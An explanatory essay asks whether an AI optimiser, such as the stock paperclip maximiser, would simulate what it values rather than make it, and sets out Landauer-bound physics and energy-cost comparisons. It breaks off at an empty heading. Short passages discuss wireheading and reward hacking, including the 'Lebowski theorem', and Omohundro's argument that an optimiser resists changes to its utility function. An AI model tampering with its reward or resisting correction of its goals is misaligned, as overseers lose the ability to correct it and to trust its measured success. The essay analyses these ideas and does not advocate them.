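# Why an optimiser might simulate what it values instead of producing it physically

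## The claim and the two premises it needs

Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence and the far future expect a capable goal-directed system to keep much of what it values as computation instead of as physical objects. The idea also appears in discussions of virtual reality and of civilisations that might live inside their own computers. Changing the contents of a computer's memory seems to take far less energy and material than mining, refining and shaping ore, so a system that pursues a great many of some thing might do better to simulate the thing than to make it. The claim depends on a premise about physics, that simulating the thing takes fewer resources than making it, and a premise about goals, that a simulated thing is the kind of thing the system was after.

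An optimiser, in these discussions, is a system that selects actions by how highly it ranks their expected results. The ranking comes from a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Economists took this model of choice from work that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The optimiser estimates how probable each outcome is under each available action, multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the products for each action and takes the action with the largest total. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, writes this as picking the policy π with the greatest expected utility, E[U | π].

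An optimiser pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so even a very capable system might aim to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe that it can affect. This paperclip maximiser is the field's stock example. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned it on a mailing list, and paperclips were chosen because they carry little emotional weight and nobody is likely to build such a machine. Paperclips also suit the present question because no one supposes that a piece of bent wire has an inner life that a good simulation might preserve.

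In its strongest form, the claim is that an optimiser will simulate the thing it values and stop making the physical version altogether. The optimiser has a limited stock of matter, energy and time, and its utility rises with the number of units of that thing, so it will use whichever method gets the most utility out of the stock. That method is simulation if two premises hold. The first is that a simulated unit, meaning a running computation whose states stand for the states of the physical unit, uses less of the stock than a physical one. The second is that the utility function counts simulated units.

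The argument depends on two premises. The resource premise holds that a simulated unit takes fewer resources to produce than a physical one. The satisfaction premise holds that the simulated unit counts towards the optimiser's goal. If a steel paperclip takes P resources and adds 1 to utility, and a simulated paperclip takes S and adds w, then a supply of R resources yields R/P utility in steel and wR/S in simulation. Simulation therefore yields more utility when w is greater than S/P, even if a simulated paperclip counts for less than a steel one. For example, if a simulated paperclip takes a thousandth of the resources, it only needs to add more than a thousandth as much utility.

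S has to include upkeep, though. A steel clip needs almost no resources once it is made, while a simulated one occupies memory and may draw power for as long as the utility function requires it to exist. The algebra also assumes that each further clip is worth as much as the last. If extra clips add less and less value, the optimiser would probably make some of each kind. It would move resources between uses until the last bit put into each brought the same gain, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013) called the resource balance principle in *Rational agents have universal drives*.

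Neither premise is enough to establish the conclusion alone. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's utility function counts only steel paperclips, and it has a computer that can simulate a clip with a billionth of the resources needed to make one. Here w is zero, so simulating clips adds no utility, however few resources it takes. Learning how little simulation requires changes the machine's beliefs about what its actions would yield but not its utility function, so it keeps making steel paperclips.

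Now suppose that the function counts a simulated clip in full, provided the simulation follows every atom. A one-gram steel clip has about 10²² atoms, and following all of them may well take more resources than making the clip. If so, the machine will make steel clips even though simulated ones would count. Arbital uses a plane ticket to show why an option that works may still not be the best choice. A $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but the traveller has no reason to buy it when somebody else sells one for $400.

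The two premises are in tension because both depend on fidelity, which is how much of the physical thing's detail a simulation keeps. Arbital supposes for illustration that an unopposed paperclip maximiser could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips. A binary counter can hold that number in 183 bits. If a counter reading were a simulation of the clips, the optimiser could reach its goal with that much memory, but hardly anyone thinks this would be a way of having 10⁵⁵ paperclips. Each added detail makes the simulated clip a better candidate for being a paperclip but also takes more resources to simulate. A defender of the claim therefore has to name one level of fidelity and show that, at that level, a simulation both takes fewer resources than physical production and satisfies the optimiser's values.

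### Three meanings of "simulating"

Part of the claim's plausibility comes from a word that covers three different activities.

An optimiser may simulate in order to plan. The expected-utility rule requires an estimate of what each action would lead to, so a paperclip maximiser might run a detailed model of a factory before building one. The simulated paperclips in the model add nothing to utility, and the optimiser can delete them once it has settled on a design. Nobody disputes that capable systems would do this, and the premise that simulating something takes fewer resources than producing it physically is enough to explain it. For example, moving a machine across the factory floor takes fewer resources in the model than in reality. If anything else, such as a prototype, a meeting or a test rig, matters only for what it helps to bring about, the optimiser can likewise replace it with whatever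 does the same job using fewer resources.

The disputed claim is that an optimiser would treat simulated clips as its final product. It would run them, count them and build no factory. Efficiency is a reason to do this only if the utility function rewards simulated clips, so that has to be established first. The claim therefore depends on the satisfaction premise, which isn't needed when the optimiser simulates clips only for planning.

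Some goals are to produce something that is itself computational. Bostrom mentions a system that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely. The computed digits don't replace physical ones that would be harder to produce, so the system isn't substituting a simulation for the real thing. The same is true of a system that produces proofs. Pursuing such a goal can still take a great deal of matter. The LessWrong entry on the *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* describes a system with the goal of solving the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, which converts all available mass into computronium, hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. An observer who found a planet made of computronium could not infer that its owner preferred simulations to real things, because the owner might have had a mathematical goal.

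Chess is a borderline case. The same game can be played on a wooden board or in a computer's memory, and few players would call the second an imitation of the first. But the chess robot in Omohundro's example gets its utility from winning games against good players, and "good players" may or may not include opponents that the robot has programmed for itself.

### Wireheading, and goals about signals

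Whether a simulation can satisfy a goal depends on what the utility function takes as its input. A world-state goal depends on the state of the external world, such as how many paperclips exist. An observation-based goal depends only on the signals the system receives, such as how many paperclips appear in its camera image. In an ordinary factory, both goals would lead to the same behaviour, because the way to get more paperclips into the image is to make more paperclips. They would lead to different behaviour once the system can produce the image by other means.

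Wireheading means raising the measure of success directly instead of bringing about what it was meant to measure. The word comes from experiments in which subjects stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes. A paperclip maximiser would be wireheading if it opened the register that stores its running total and wrote in a larger number. Building a simulation that satisfies its original utility function is different, because the higher total then correctly reflects that the system has more of what that function rewards.

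For a world-state goal, the difference is plain. The optimiser ranks possible futures by the clips they contain, so tampering with the register gains it nothing. For an observation-based goal, the difference nearly disappears. If utility depends only on the camera picture, a computer-generated picture of a full warehouse satisfies the goal completely, and only the designers, who wanted a real warehouse, have grounds to call it wireheading. The so-called Lebowski theorem, a half-serious prediction that a sufficiently capable system will hack its own reward before it takes on any harder task, relies on observation-based goals for its plausibility.

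An optimiser could also make simulated clips count by editing its utility function to include them, but it has a strong reason not to. Omohundro argued that his chess robot would resist a change that made it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Similarly, a machine that counts only steel clips would predict that its edited successor would make fewer of them. The exceptions are narrow. Bostrom allowed that an agent might drop part of its utility function when storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth, but the distinction between steel and simulated clips would take up very little storage. So the satisfaction premise has to be true of the goal the system already has, because an optimiser cannot be expected to change its goal to save money.

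### Where the premises come from

The claim seems to have no standard statement, and its parts come from different writers. The premise that simulation takes fewer resources than physical production is much better documented than the other premise.

The usual source for the claim is Omohundro's account of "drives", which are tendencies that systems with very different final goals will share unless something in their goals counteracts them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro described rational self-improving systems as devices for converting space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) into expected utility. The efficiency drive is the tendency to get more utility from the same resources. Most of his examples are ordinary, such as better algorithms, data compression and atomically precise structures. But he also said there is "tremendous economic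 pressure to convert things from being physical to being virtual", a trend he said he did not cherish. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) also lists "the virtualization of the physical" among the results of the efficiency drive.

Omohundro makes his most explicit version of the claim on a slide in *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation* (2010), where he writes "Much cheaper to move bits than atoms" and gives as examples telepresence, virtual worlds and the Nike brand, a story that goes beyond the shoes. In each example, a human customer wants an experience or a story and will accept a virtual one, so the examples are weak evidence about an optimiser with a goal picked at random. On the same slide, he asks why anyone would bother with the graphics, and mentions a pressure to simulate "deeper and deeper into the cognitive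 system". Taken literally, this pressure leads from simulating objects to acting on the mind that perceives them, which is closer to wireheading.

None of these passages addresses whether a virtual version would satisfy the machine's goal. Without knowing that, we can't infer from the efficiency drive whether the machine would simulate what it values. If only steel paperclips count towards its goal, efficiency means using thinner wire and wasting less. Omohundro left virtualisation out when he restated the drive in 2013 as the aim of making every joule, atom and bit of storage count towards expected utility. This is a safer claim because it holds whether or not a paperclip maximiser values virtual clips.

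Omohundro himself also weakened the cost premise in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). He explained that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat (the Landauer bound), and that reversible computing can largely avoid this because it erases almost nothing. He then said that construction has no minimum heat requirement in principle, because a builder that knew the position of every atom and bond could recover the energy of each bond as it formed, much as a car recovers energy when braking. If that is right, computing has no energy advantage over building at the physical limit, and the cost premise has to rest on what practical machines can do. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, who was in the audience, objected that the molecular factory Omohundro was describing could make only a limited class of things, "and certainly not reversibly".

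The talk contains enough figures for a rough comparison. Omohundro credited Drexler's designs with a factory that makes a kilogram of product an hour on 1.3 kilowatts, and a mechanical computer that performs a billion operations a second on 60 nanowatts. Making a gram of product would then take about 4,700 joules, enough energy for about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than one operation for every hundred atoms in a one-gram steel clip. Neither machine exists, and the factory's products would not be steel, so the individual figures deserve little weight. But together they suggest that simulating the clip's shape and stiffness would take much less energy than making it, while simulating its atoms would take more before the first step was complete.

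The broader idea of a universe in which computing has displaced nearly everything else is older. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) predicted that intelligent machines would spread through space and that competition would then push them to use matter ever more finely, until "grossly physical homesteading" gave way to computation at minimum energy. He estimated that 10¹⁵ bits could encode a human brain and that a body with its surroundings would need a thousand times more, so a city of a million people would need 10²⁴ bits. At a hundred atoms per bit, the solar system's 10⁵⁶ atoms could store 10³⁰ such cities.

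These numbers are so favourable because Moravec leaves out nearly all the physical detail. A brain has something like 10²⁶ atoms, and his encoding of it would occupy 10¹⁷, a saving of a factor of a billion. He assumes that a mind is substrate-independent, meaning that a system has one because of its pattern of causal organisation, whatever its material. He wrote that a person recreated with enough fidelity "would be as alive there as anywhere". So for persons he supplies the satisfaction premise as well as the cost premise. He does not supply the satisfaction premise for paperclips, and it is hard to see which pattern in a bent wire would play the part that thought plays in a brain.

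In Moravec's essay, the competitive pressure continues after everything is virtual. Human minds that have moved into the machines bring simulated bodies and scenery with them, so they need more computation than programs that have neither, which puts them at a disadvantage. Moravec expected many of them to first replace the simulated body, and the parts of the mind that interpret its senses, with simpler programs that represent only the details a person notices. They might then replace their inner thought processes bit by bit, until what remains is no longer human. His model of an efficient inhabitant is the chess program, which works on a compact mathematical representation of the position without simulating the board or pieces.

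The mechanism here is a market in which entities that cannot pay for their memory and computing cycles shrink or vanish, and their values lose influence with them. That could explain why a future population would value cheap, virtual things, but only through a change in which entities make up the population. A paperclip maximiser without rivals faces no such pressure, and it has no reason to accept a paperclip that takes fewer resources than its utility function already allows.

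## The least energy that physics requires for changing bits and for moving matter

Omohundro's slogan that bits are easier to move than atoms may be true only of present machines, or it may be a law of nature. If it is a law, it must follow from the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for each kind of operation, however good the engineering. Physicists have studied this minimum for bits since 1961, and the minimum for matter follows from textbook mechanics and chemistry.

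### The heat released by erasing one bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer considered a simple memory in which a particle can rest in either of two wells separated by a hump. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. He analysed an operation he called "restore to one", which leaves the particle in the right well wherever it started. Physicists now call this erasure, because afterwards nobody can tell from the memory what it held before.

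Erasure takes no net energy if the operator knows where the particle is. If it is on the left, she can push it over the hump and slow it down on the far side, which returns the energy of the push. If it is on the right, she does nothing. But a computer's circuits normally do the same thing whatever the data, and Landauer showed that no single push can work for both starting positions in a system without friction. The laws of mechanics also work in reverse, so if such a push were reversed, a particle that starts at rest in the right well would have to end up in two different places. A procedure that works for both starting positions therefore needs surroundings that can absorb energy.

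The minimum amount of energy follows from entropy. A system with W equally likely states has entropy S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the erasure the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards it has one possible state and its entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

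Q ≥ kT ln 2.

This minimum, the Landauer bound, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, at 300 kelvin. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a review by Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), gives the rounded figure of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts.

*The physics of forgetting* uses a memory made of a box that holds a single gas molecule, which leads to the same number. A partition divides the box in half, and the bit is the side the molecule is on. To erase the bit, an operator removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. A one-molecule gas in volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes work equal to the integral of kT/V from V/2 to V, which is kT ln 2. The molecule's energy does not change at constant temperature, so all the work leaves the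 box as heat.

The same method covers operations that destroy only part of the information. In another of Landauer's examples, a machine with three bits replaces the first two with the third, and replaces the third with the logical AND of the first two. Eight equally likely starting states lead to only four final ones, two with probability 1/8 and two with probability 3/8. The entropy falls from 2.08k to 1.26k, so the machine must release at least 0.82 kT. (Landauer printed 1.18, which appears to be the loss in bits, before multiplication by ln 2.)

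### Tests, and the price of speed

For half a century the bound was only theoretical, because the heat involved is so small. A group in Lyon reported the first direct measurement in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it more fully. The group's memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, that a laser held in a double well much like Landauer's. They lowered the barrier, drove the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. As they lengthened the cycle, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there. The bound applies to the average because the heat varies from run to run.

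Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer then ran a more precise test, described in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). They tracked a particle and applied electrical forces that imitated the two wells, so they could choose the wells' shape. They also ran a comparable cycle that erased nothing, and *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015) cites this comparison as the evidence that the erasure itself produces the heat. Other groups have tested the principle with nanomagnets, a single atom, superconducting circuits and a micromechanical oscillator. According to *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022), several classical and quantum experiments have confirmed that slow erasure can reach the bound, while fast erasure generally takes far more energy.

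Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how much more. For a particle in a symmetric double well, the least work W needed to erase the bit in time τ satisfies

ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ).

Here Var(x) measures the spread of the particle's position, and D is its diffusion constant. Their ratio is roughly the time the particle takes to wander across its memory cell. An erasure that lasts three times as long requires at most about twice the Landauer bound. The extra term comes from friction. Drag is proportional to speed, so moving the particle a fixed distance in half the time takes twice the work.

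Proesmans and colleagues found that the work above the bound was 5.7 times the theoretical minimum in the Lyon experiment and 3.1 times in the feedback trap. These ratios reflect the procedures the experimenters chose. The optimal procedures require sudden jumps in the forces, which real equipment can only approximate.

A bead in water is also a slow memory, and other kinds could be erased much faster. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, analysed a bit that consists of the presence or absence of one electron-like particle, in strong contact with its surroundings. Their results suggest that the shortest timescale for erasure is about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. That is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds at 300 kelvin. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) gives a coefficient of about 2.58 for this model, which implies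 that an erasure lasting a nanosecond would need only about 0.01% more energy than the bound. If engineers could build anything like this, speed alone would add little to the energy needed for erasure. However, the model assumes very fine control, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that erasure with no chance of error would take unlimited time, energy or complexity of control.

### Computing without erasing

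The bound applies only to discarding information. Moving a bit, or copying it onto a blank memory, need not release any heat. A circuit can also use around kT of energy to carry a signal without dissipating that energy. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), Landauer wrote that the field's early estimates had all been misleading. He recalled that researchers in the 1950s had assumed that every logical step must dissipate around kT, because a signal has to stand out from thermal noise.

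People still argue about whether the energy needed to hold a reliable bit must be lost when the bit is erased. The blogger Jacob Cannell has estimated that a reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, some fifty times the Landauer bound. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, accepts that a reliable bit may need to hold that much energy but points out that a circuit can recover most of it when it erases the bit. Cannell answered that conventional circuits dissipate all of it and that almost nobody is working on the alternative. Both claims can be true, because Cannell's is about the hardware people know how to build and the post's is about what the laws of physics allow.

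An operation is logically reversible, and so discards no information, if its output determines its input. NOT is reversible, but AND is not, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Landauer knew in 1961 that a larger operation could include AND and keep enough of the input to be reversible. He thought this was useless in practice, because the machine would fill its memory with leftover data and clearing it would use up the energy saved.

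His IBM colleague Charles Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way round the problem. His machine records every step on a history tape. When it finishes, it copies the answer onto blank tape and then runs the computation backwards, which clears the history one step at a time. Because the history follows from the input, the machine can undo it without discarding anything, leaving only the input and the answer. By 1991 Landauer himself was writing, in *Information is Physical*, that computing has no unavoidable energy consumption per step.

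Bennett later described machines that could run such a program in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli proposed one in which frictionless balls carry out logical operations by colliding. It computes at constant speed and dissipates nothing, but it needs perfect isolation from outside disturbance. Another kind tolerates heat. Its molecular parts jiggle backwards and forwards through the steps of the computation, and a weak force makes them drift forwards. The energy lost per step is proportional to that force, so it approaches zero as the force weakens and the machine slows down. Bennett thought that some of the chemistry of living cells, such as the copying of DNA into RNA, comes close to working this way.

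### Wolpert's generalised bound

Landauer's derivation assumes a single bit with even odds and surroundings at one temperature. The physicist David Wolpert has been prominent in extending it with stochastic thermodynamics, a newer branch of physics that covers systems changing quickly and far from equilibrium. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, start from the equation

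σ = ΔS + Σ Qᵢ/(kTᵢ),

in which ΔS is the change in the computer's entropy in units of k, Qᵢ is the heat that flows into surroundings at temperature Tᵢ, and σ is the entropy production, the total increase in entropy. The second law makes σ zero or greater. With surroundings at a single temperature, the computer must therefore release heat of at least kT times the drop in its entropy. This generalised bound covers any computation and any mixture of inputs. The computer's design then determines how far σ rises above zero.

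One contribution to σ is the mismatch cost. A device wastes the least energy on one particular mixture of inputs and more on any other. Suppose an eraser works perfectly for bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and releases exactly kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT, per bit. If it receives bits that are 1 nine times out of ten, their entropy is only 0.33k per bit, but the eraser still releases 0.69 kT. The difference, about 0.37 kT, is waste. If the bit is always 1, the whole 0.69 kT is waste, because resetting a bit whose value is known requires no energy in principle.

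Correlations lead to waste too. Two bits that always match hold only one bit of entropy together, but erasing them separately releases 2kT ln 2 of heat. An ordinary computer also repeats the same physical process at every tick of its clock while the statistics of its data change, so the process cannot suit the data every time. Wolpert and colleagues call the plain Landauer bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", because nearly all the heat comes from σ. Researchers are still working out these additions. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026), for example, describes how the mismatch cost can set a lower limit on the waste without knowledge of every detail of the hardware.

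Wolpert also doubts that reversible computing saves any energy. In Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he argues that reusing the machine requires erasing everything it stored along the way, as well as the old input, and that this cancels the savings. Bennett's procedure seems to answer the first part, because it clears the stored history by running the computation backwards instead of erasing it. The old input is harder to deal with, because if it came from outside and the machine has no other record of it, replacing it requires kT ln 2 of energy for each random bit.

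The disagreement may be partly about what to compare a reversible computer with. It could use much less energy than a machine that dissipates energy at every AND, but no less than an ideal irreversible machine that made use of every correlation in its data, because the generalised bound requires that machine to dissipate energy only for the overall drop in entropy. In both cases the unavoidable dissipation depends on how much unpredictable data enters and leaves, not on the number of steps in between. An optimiser that simulates paperclips from a starting state it chose itself would have very little unpredictable data to clear. It would still face the losses from speed and mismatch, and it would have to correct any errors from noise.

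### Objections to the bound

Physicists often use Landauer's principle to explain why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, cannot break the second law. The demon has to remember what it saw, and erasing those memories takes at least as much energy as the sorting gained. The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton object that this explanation is either unnecessary or insufficient, because the principle is itself derived from the second law. Bennett considers this the best of the objections to the principle and largely concedes the logical point. The objection matters little for comparing bits with atoms, because anyone who accepts the second law can still use the bound.

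The philosopher Orly Shenker objected more directly that a computer running a fixed program from a known start passes through a single sequence of states. It never merges two possibilities into one, so it is unclear why it should have to dissipate energy for doing so. Bennett answers that the energy is needed because the hardware is able to merge them. When the barrier between 0 and 1 comes down, the particle can move through twice as much space, and no work is extracted from the expansion. Compressing it back then takes kT ln 2 of work. This is the same waste that Wolpert calls mismatch cost. Bennett agrees with Shenker that the merging is avoidable, but only if the program is rewritten in reversible form.

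The bound has some exceptions, or at least refinements. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a proposal in which the memory passes its entropy to spinning particles, so that erasure uses up angular momentum instead of energy. They also report that erasure can release less heat than the standard bound if the memory already shares correlations with its surroundings. Both cases use up another ordered resource that somebody had to prepare. *Deriving Landauer's erasure principle from statistical mechanics* argues that rejecting the principle altogether requires giving up a basic postulate of statistical mechanics. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online research notebook last updated in 2025, still calls the result "somewhat disputed", but the laboratory results make it hard to believe that the bound is badly wrong for ordinary bits.

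### Moving, lifting and refining matter

There is no minimum energy for moving matter between places at the same height either. A one-gram object moving at one metre per second has 0.0005 joules of kinetic energy, and a suitable brake can in principle recover all of it. Landauer's operator does this on a small scale when she pushes a particle over a hump and slows it down on the other side. The post on the brain's limits gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. The same is true of the metal in the drive.

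Friction has to be low for this to work. If drag is proportional to speed, as in a thick fluid, carrying an object a distance d in time τ takes work proportional to d²/τ, so taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. Proesmans and colleagues use the same relation to explain the extra term in their formula for erasing a bit, because erasing their bit involves dragging a particle. Dry friction doesn't shrink like this at low speed, so the load would have to float or hang on something like a magnetic bearing.

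Lifting is different because the object ends up with more energy than it had. Raising a mass m by a height h takes at least mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Lifting more slowly doesn't reduce this minimum, although lowering the object again can return all of the energy.

The minimum energy for a chemical change also depends on the starting and final states. Most iron on Earth's surface is bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least the difference in free energy between the oxide and the separate elements. A very slow electrical process could approach this minimum, and a battery could later return the energy by recombining the iron with oxygen. Bending iron wire into a paperclip takes almost no energy in principle, because straight and bent wire have nearly the same free energy, though real bending always warms the metal.

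Putting disordered matter in order follows the same rule as erasing a bit. In an even mixture of two kinds of atom, each position could hold either kind, so separating them completely takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per atom. This minimum applies to the builder that Omohundro imagined, because it must first learn every atom's position. Bennett showed that measurement need not dissipate any energy, but the builder must store the results, and it has to use energy to clear its memory before starting on the next disordered batch.

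### One gram of iron

Lifting a one-gram clip one metre takes 0.001 × 9.81 × 1, or about 0.0098 joules. At the Landauer bound of 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the same energy could erase 3.4 × 10¹⁸ bits, or about 430 petabytes of memory.

Refining the iron takes far more energy. Separating a mole of the ore haematite, Fe₂O₃, into iron and oxygen at room temperature requires about 742 kilojoules of free energy. Each mole of ore yields two moles of iron, which weigh 111.7 grams, so the minimum is about 6.6 kilojoules per gram of iron. That is enough energy for about 2.3 × 10²⁴ bit erasures.

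By this calculation, changing a bit takes vastly less energy than refining or lifting a gram of metal, though much of the difference comes from comparing one bit with about 10²² atoms. Refining iron takes as much energy per atom as erasing about 215 bits, while lifting it takes as much energy for roughly every 3,000 atoms as erasing one bit. A simulation that erased more than about 215 bits per atom over its whole run would use more energy than the theoretical minimum for refining the iron, even on a computer operating at the Landauer bound.

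The 6.6 kilojoules also depend on where the optimiser starts. An iron meteorite already contains metal, so a machine that found one would not need this energy to produce it. The energy also stays in the clip, where a suitable battery could recover it, although an optimiser that values paperclips would not do this. The blank memory that a simulated clip occupies is also a store of useful energy. As Landauer pointed out, bits that all start in a known state can absorb heat and cool their surroundings as they become random. The optimiser would also have to refine the material for the memory.

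If the only source of iron is ore and the computer is almost perfectly reversible, simulation has an advantage in theory, because it has no minimum energy per step, while making the steel clip requires at least 6.6 kilojoules per gram. The advantage shrinks or reverses if the metal is already available or if the computer erases a lot of data. The minimum energy for changing either a memory or a piece of metal depends only on its starting and final states, and a slow and reversible enough process can approach that minimum. So physics doesn't imply that changing bits always takes less energy than moving matter, and a defender of the resource premise has to argue from how far actual computers and factories fall short of these limits.

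## Measured costs of computing, manufacturing and simulating matter

Making steel from ore takes roughly three times the thermodynamic minimum energy, while the best chips use millions of times the minimum for each operation. Simulating a paperclip can still take far less energy than making one from steel, because the simulation can leave out most of the clip's physical detail.

### Chips, steel and memory

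Forethought's rough research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule. To compare this with the Landauer bound, the note assumes that each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which discards about 8 bits. It rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the bound, a joule would then be enough for about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about three million times as many as today. Forethought expects the present kind of chip to improve only about 200-fold, and the rest of the gain would need a different technology.

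Both figures in this comparison are rough. Chips reach 10¹³ operations per joule only with low-precision numbers, and most scientific simulations need higher precision. The figure of 10 discarded bits assumes a circuit that discards almost no information in its intermediate steps. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard information, so its minimum energy use is higher and today's chips are closer to that minimum.

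Computers also use energy to move data between the processor and main memory, very roughly 10 picojoules (10⁻¹¹ joules) per bit, or somewhat less if the memory sits right beside the processor. Fetching one 8-bit number therefore takes several hundred times as much energy as operating on it. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, so this energy use is due to present engineering.

Industry figures put the energy needed to make steel from ore at roughly 20 megajoules per kilogram, mostly from coal. Melting scrap in an electric furnace takes perhaps a tenth as much, and drawing steel into wire adds a little more. A one-gram clip made from ore therefore takes about 20 kilojoules, of which at least 6.6 are needed to separate the iron from its oxygen. This limits further energy savings in making steel from ore to about a factor of three, while the energy efficiency of chips might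 improve a millionfold.

Without reversible computing, even that improvement would not be enough for a very detailed simulation. Present chips can perform 2 × 10¹⁷ operations with 20 kilojoules, or one for every 55,000 atoms in the clip. If both industries reached their limits, the 6.6 kilojoules would be enough for 18 operations per atom at Forethought's ceiling, far fewer than are needed to calculate where an atom will move next.

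A simulated clip also needs upkeep, which depends on the kind of memory. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the machine has to restore it many times a second. Idle server memory uses about a tenth of a watt per gigabyte. A 20-terabyte hard drive uses about 5 watts while it spins, or about 400 times less per byte. Flash memory and magnetic tape keep their data for years without power, though somebody eventually has to copy the data onto fresh material. Storage doesn't require power in principle, because a bit behind a high enough energy barrier stays where it is. The power mostly provides quick access, which an optimiser might not need for clips that nobody will use.

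### One paperclip at three levels of detail

The least detailed simulation is a tally that goes up by one for each clip. Adding one to a binary number changes two bits on average, because the last digit changes every time, the one before it every second time, the next every fourth time, and so on. Erasing two bits at the Landauer bound takes 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even this is avoidable, because a counter's new value determines its old one, so counting discards no information. On a present machine, reading a 64-bit number from main memory and writing it back takes about a nanojoule. The energy that goes into one steel clip would be enough for more than ten trillion such updates.

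A geometric model records the clip's shape, for example as a mesh of small triangles. Ten megabytes is more than enough for a piece of bent wire. Writing that much to memory takes about a millijoule, roughly 25 million times less energy than making the clip. But storing the model soon uses more energy than writing it did. In idle server memory it draws a milliwatt, so after about eight months it has used as much energy as it took to make the steel clip. On a spinning hard drive, this would take about 250 years.

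The optimiser could avoid most of this by storing the shape once and recording only each clip's position and orientation, which would take at most a hundred bytes per clip. The clips would then differ only in those few numbers, so the model would again be close to a tally.

The most detailed of the three models follows every atom. One gram of iron has about 1.1 × 10²² atoms. If the simulation uses 100 bits for each and erases the old state whenever it writes a new one, the minimum for one complete update at 300 kelvin is

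1.1 × 10²² × 100 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10³ joules.

By the third update, the simulation would have used more energy than the theoretical minimum for refining the iron. Atoms in a metal vibrate with a period of around 100 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so programs usually advance them by about one femtosecond at a time. Simulating one second therefore takes about 10¹⁵ updates and a minimum of about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what humanity uses in two days.

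Storing the clip's state would also take a lot of matter, because its 1.1 × 10²⁴ bits would fill about 4.6 billion 30-terabyte hard drives. Even at Moravec's hundred atoms per bit, the memory would contain 10,000 times as many atoms as the clip, so an optimiser short of matter would do better to make the clip physically.

The figure of 100 bits per atom is an assumption and could be too high or too low. *Simulation Inferences*, an online essay on how large a computer would have to be to simulate a universe, cites the cryptographer Ralph Merkle's upper bound of 100 bits for describing an atom in brain tissue, and an older encoding that needs only 24.5 bits. Working programs use more. *MD Simulation of Hundred-Billion-Metal-Atom Cascade Collision on Sunway Taihulight* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for metals that stores 104 bytes, or 832 bits, per atom, even though it was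 designed to save memory. At 832 bits per atom, one update would take at least 26 kilojoules, which is more energy than making the clip from ore takes.

An ideal encoding would need far fewer bits. The measured entropy of iron at room temperature corresponds to about 4.7 bits per atom, the least that could record the exact state of a typical piece of iron at that temperature. This would lower the minimum energy for a simulated second to about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, but nobody knows how to run a simulation on data packed so tightly.

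The most important assumption behind the 3 × 10¹⁸ joule minimum is that each update erases the old state. Reversible computing would avoid this particular minimum, because Newton's laws are reversible and a programmer can in principle write the update to be reversible too. The figure is therefore a limit on ordinary computers at room temperature, not on every possible simulation.

### What present machines use

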